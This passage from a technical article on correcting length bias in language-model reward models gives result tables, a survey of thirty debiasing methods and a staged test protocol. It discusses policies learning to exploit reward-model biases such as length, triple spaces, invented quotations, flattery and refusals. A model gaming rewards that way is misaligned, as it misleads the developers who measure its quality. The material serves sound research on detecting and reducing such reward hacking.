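| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The regression reversed the sign of the within-prompt correlation for all three Skywork models and strengthened the AllenAI model's preference for shorter answers. This is probably because the regression pools scores across prompts, so its correction includes differences between prompts even when applied to answers to the same prompt, where the bias was much smaller.

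On GSM8K the error went the other way.

| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation, original | After regression | After probe | Accuracy, original | After regression | After probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.297 | +0.015 | −0.005 | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | +0.030 | +0.146 | +0.001 | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.022 | +0.112 | −0.007 | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
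| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −0.005 | +0.134 | −0.008 | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −0.024 | +0.074 | −0.013 | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

The four newer models had almost no length preference within prompts before the correction, and the regression made them prefer longer solutions. Harder problems probably need longer solutions and get lower scores, so length was correlated with low scores across prompts, and the regression corrected for this by raising the scores of longer solutions. The AllenAI model lost 3.6 points of accuracy.

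The probe did better because it compares long and short answers to the same prompt. It moved the within-prompt correlation towards zero for every model on AlpacaEval and improved the win rate for four of the five. But on GSM8K, it made a real difference only for DeBERTa, the one model with a strong length bias.

The probe brought the AllenAI model's within-prompt correlation almost to zero, but the model's win rate fell to 46.2%, the worst result in the table. Its mild preference for shorter answers may have been useful information, or the probe may have removed something else along with that preference. A correlation therefore cannot replace a measurement of quality, even when it is measured on the policy's own answers.

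These results do not settle which correction is better. The regression's win rates all lie within two points of an even split, but Lamparth and colleagues used it at full strength without tuning it for each reward model. Three members of that team, including Fein and Lamparth, also helped develop the probe. In their own tests, Huang and colleagues used different reward models and stronger policies, and those policies gained seven to ten points from the regression, so a correction's effect evidently depends on where developers apply it.

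### What thirty published methods reported

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in reward models or preference training. None reported enough to establish success by the survey's definition.

In five of the 30, quality fell in at least one setting. These include the balanced data of Singhal and colleagues and, based on the re-tests above, the methods of Huang and colleagues and Fein and colleagues. Another twelve reported better policies but did not track a stated set of other unwanted features. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on policy quality. No work in the survey measured how confident the optimised policy's answers were.

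The twelve include Shen and colleagues' product of experts, the published method closest to a bias-only model for length. Judges preferred the policy trained with it, but both sets of test prompts came from the same dialogue data, and nobody checked whether the policy had become more confident, more flattering or quicker to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues are in the same group. Besides measuring win rates, they tested whether their policies followed precise instructions, such as a required format. For both policies, accuracy was 1.6 points higher with the corrected reward than with the ordinary one. This makes a general loss of ability less likely but doesn't rule out problems with confidence or flattery.

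A lack of evidence that a correction worked does not show that it failed. The standard is also strict, because it requires every listed unwanted feature to stay the same, while most developers would accept a slight increase in formatting if quality improved a lot. *BIASREDUCER*, which the survey does not include, comes closer to the standard because Liu and colleagues tested it with best-of-N as well as reinforcement learning and measured sycophancy as well as quality, though they did not measure confidence.

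### Features that nobody listed

The definitions and any test based on them require developers to name the unwanted features in advance. If none of the measured features changed, the policy may still have learned to exploit an unwanted feature that developers did not measure.

Automated searches can add biases to the list. Lamparth and colleagues describe a search by Zifan Wang and colleagues, who examined the reward model used in the GRPO experiment. Of 17 candidate attributes, the reward model favoured ten that a strong language model judged undesirable, including triple spaces between words and invented quotations. A policy may not learn to exploit every bias a search finds, so developers still have to measure each one in the policy's answers.

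Checking more features also produces more false alarms. With five independent features and a 5% false-positive rate for each, there is a 23% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Developers should repeat the measurement on new prompts before acting on a small change in a single feature.

For confidence, calibration error and discrimination are better measures than the average, because they show whether confidence still matches accuracy.

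### A test protocol

The tests below are ordered from least to most computing power required, so that a bad correction fails early. They follow Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations where those apply, adapted to a bias-only model.

1. **Write down what counts as success.** Choose a measure of quality, such as the accuracy of free-form answers, and a judge other than the source of the training labels. List the unwanted features, with at least length, stated confidence, sycophancy, formatting and refusals. Decide how large a change in each would matter.
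2. **Test the ordinary reward model on padded answers.** If it is already neutral or prefers the unpadded version, subtract nothing. Use the kinds of prompts that the policy will face.
3. **Test the corrected reward model on the same set.** Measure its preference for padded and for complete answers, its within-prompt correlation with length, and its accuracy on longer-chosen and shorter-chosen pairs. Record the standard deviation of its scores as well, since a change of scale alters the effect of the KL penalty. If it now clearly penalises harmless padding or prefers truncated answers more often, reduce the subtraction before going on.
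4. **Run best-of-N with both reward models.** Have at least two starting policies from different model families write the answers, and let both reward models choose from the same ones. Compare quality and every listed feature in the answers they pick.
5. **Train policies on both rewards.** Use the same starting policies, several values of the KL penalty and at least four seeds per setting. Compare policies at similar KL divergence, and include the starting policy to see what training does without the correction.
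6. **Try smaller subtractions.** Repeat the comparison with a quarter, half and three quarters of the correction.

With a frozen bias-only model, the last step does not require new reward models. The main model r has learned approximately the full preference minus the bias b, so developers can add part of the bias back:

reward = r(x, y) + (1 − c) · b(x, y)

The reward is fully corrected at c = 1 and is the uncorrected ensemble at c = 0. If the ensemble at c = 0 behaves differently from an ordinary reward model, training has not produced a clean subtraction, and retraining with the bias-only term multiplied by c is safer.

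In steps 4 and 5, a judge that favours long answers can make a good correction look bad. A length-controlled win rate reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a case where one model's length-controlled win rate varied between 23% and 29% when only the instruction about answer length changed. Comparing policies whose answers have similar average lengths is a useful additional check.

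The results then determine how much to subtract.

| Result for the optimised policies | What to do |
|---|---|
| Quality rises and no other listed feature gets worse | Keep the subtraction |
| Quality rises but another feature gets worse | Try a smaller subtraction, or add that feature to the bias-only model and test again |
| Quality falls, and some smaller subtraction beats no subtraction | Use the smaller subtraction |
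| Quality falls, and no smaller subtraction beats none | Subtract nothing |
| Quality stays the same and answers get shorter | Keep the subtraction only if shorter answers are wanted and no other feature gets worse |
| Nothing changes | Subtract nothing |

If the correction lowers quality at every strength, developers can look for a narrower cue, for example by letting the weight on length depend on the type of prompt. If the correction helps one starting policy and harms another, they should use it only with the policy it helps and test again whenever that policy changes.
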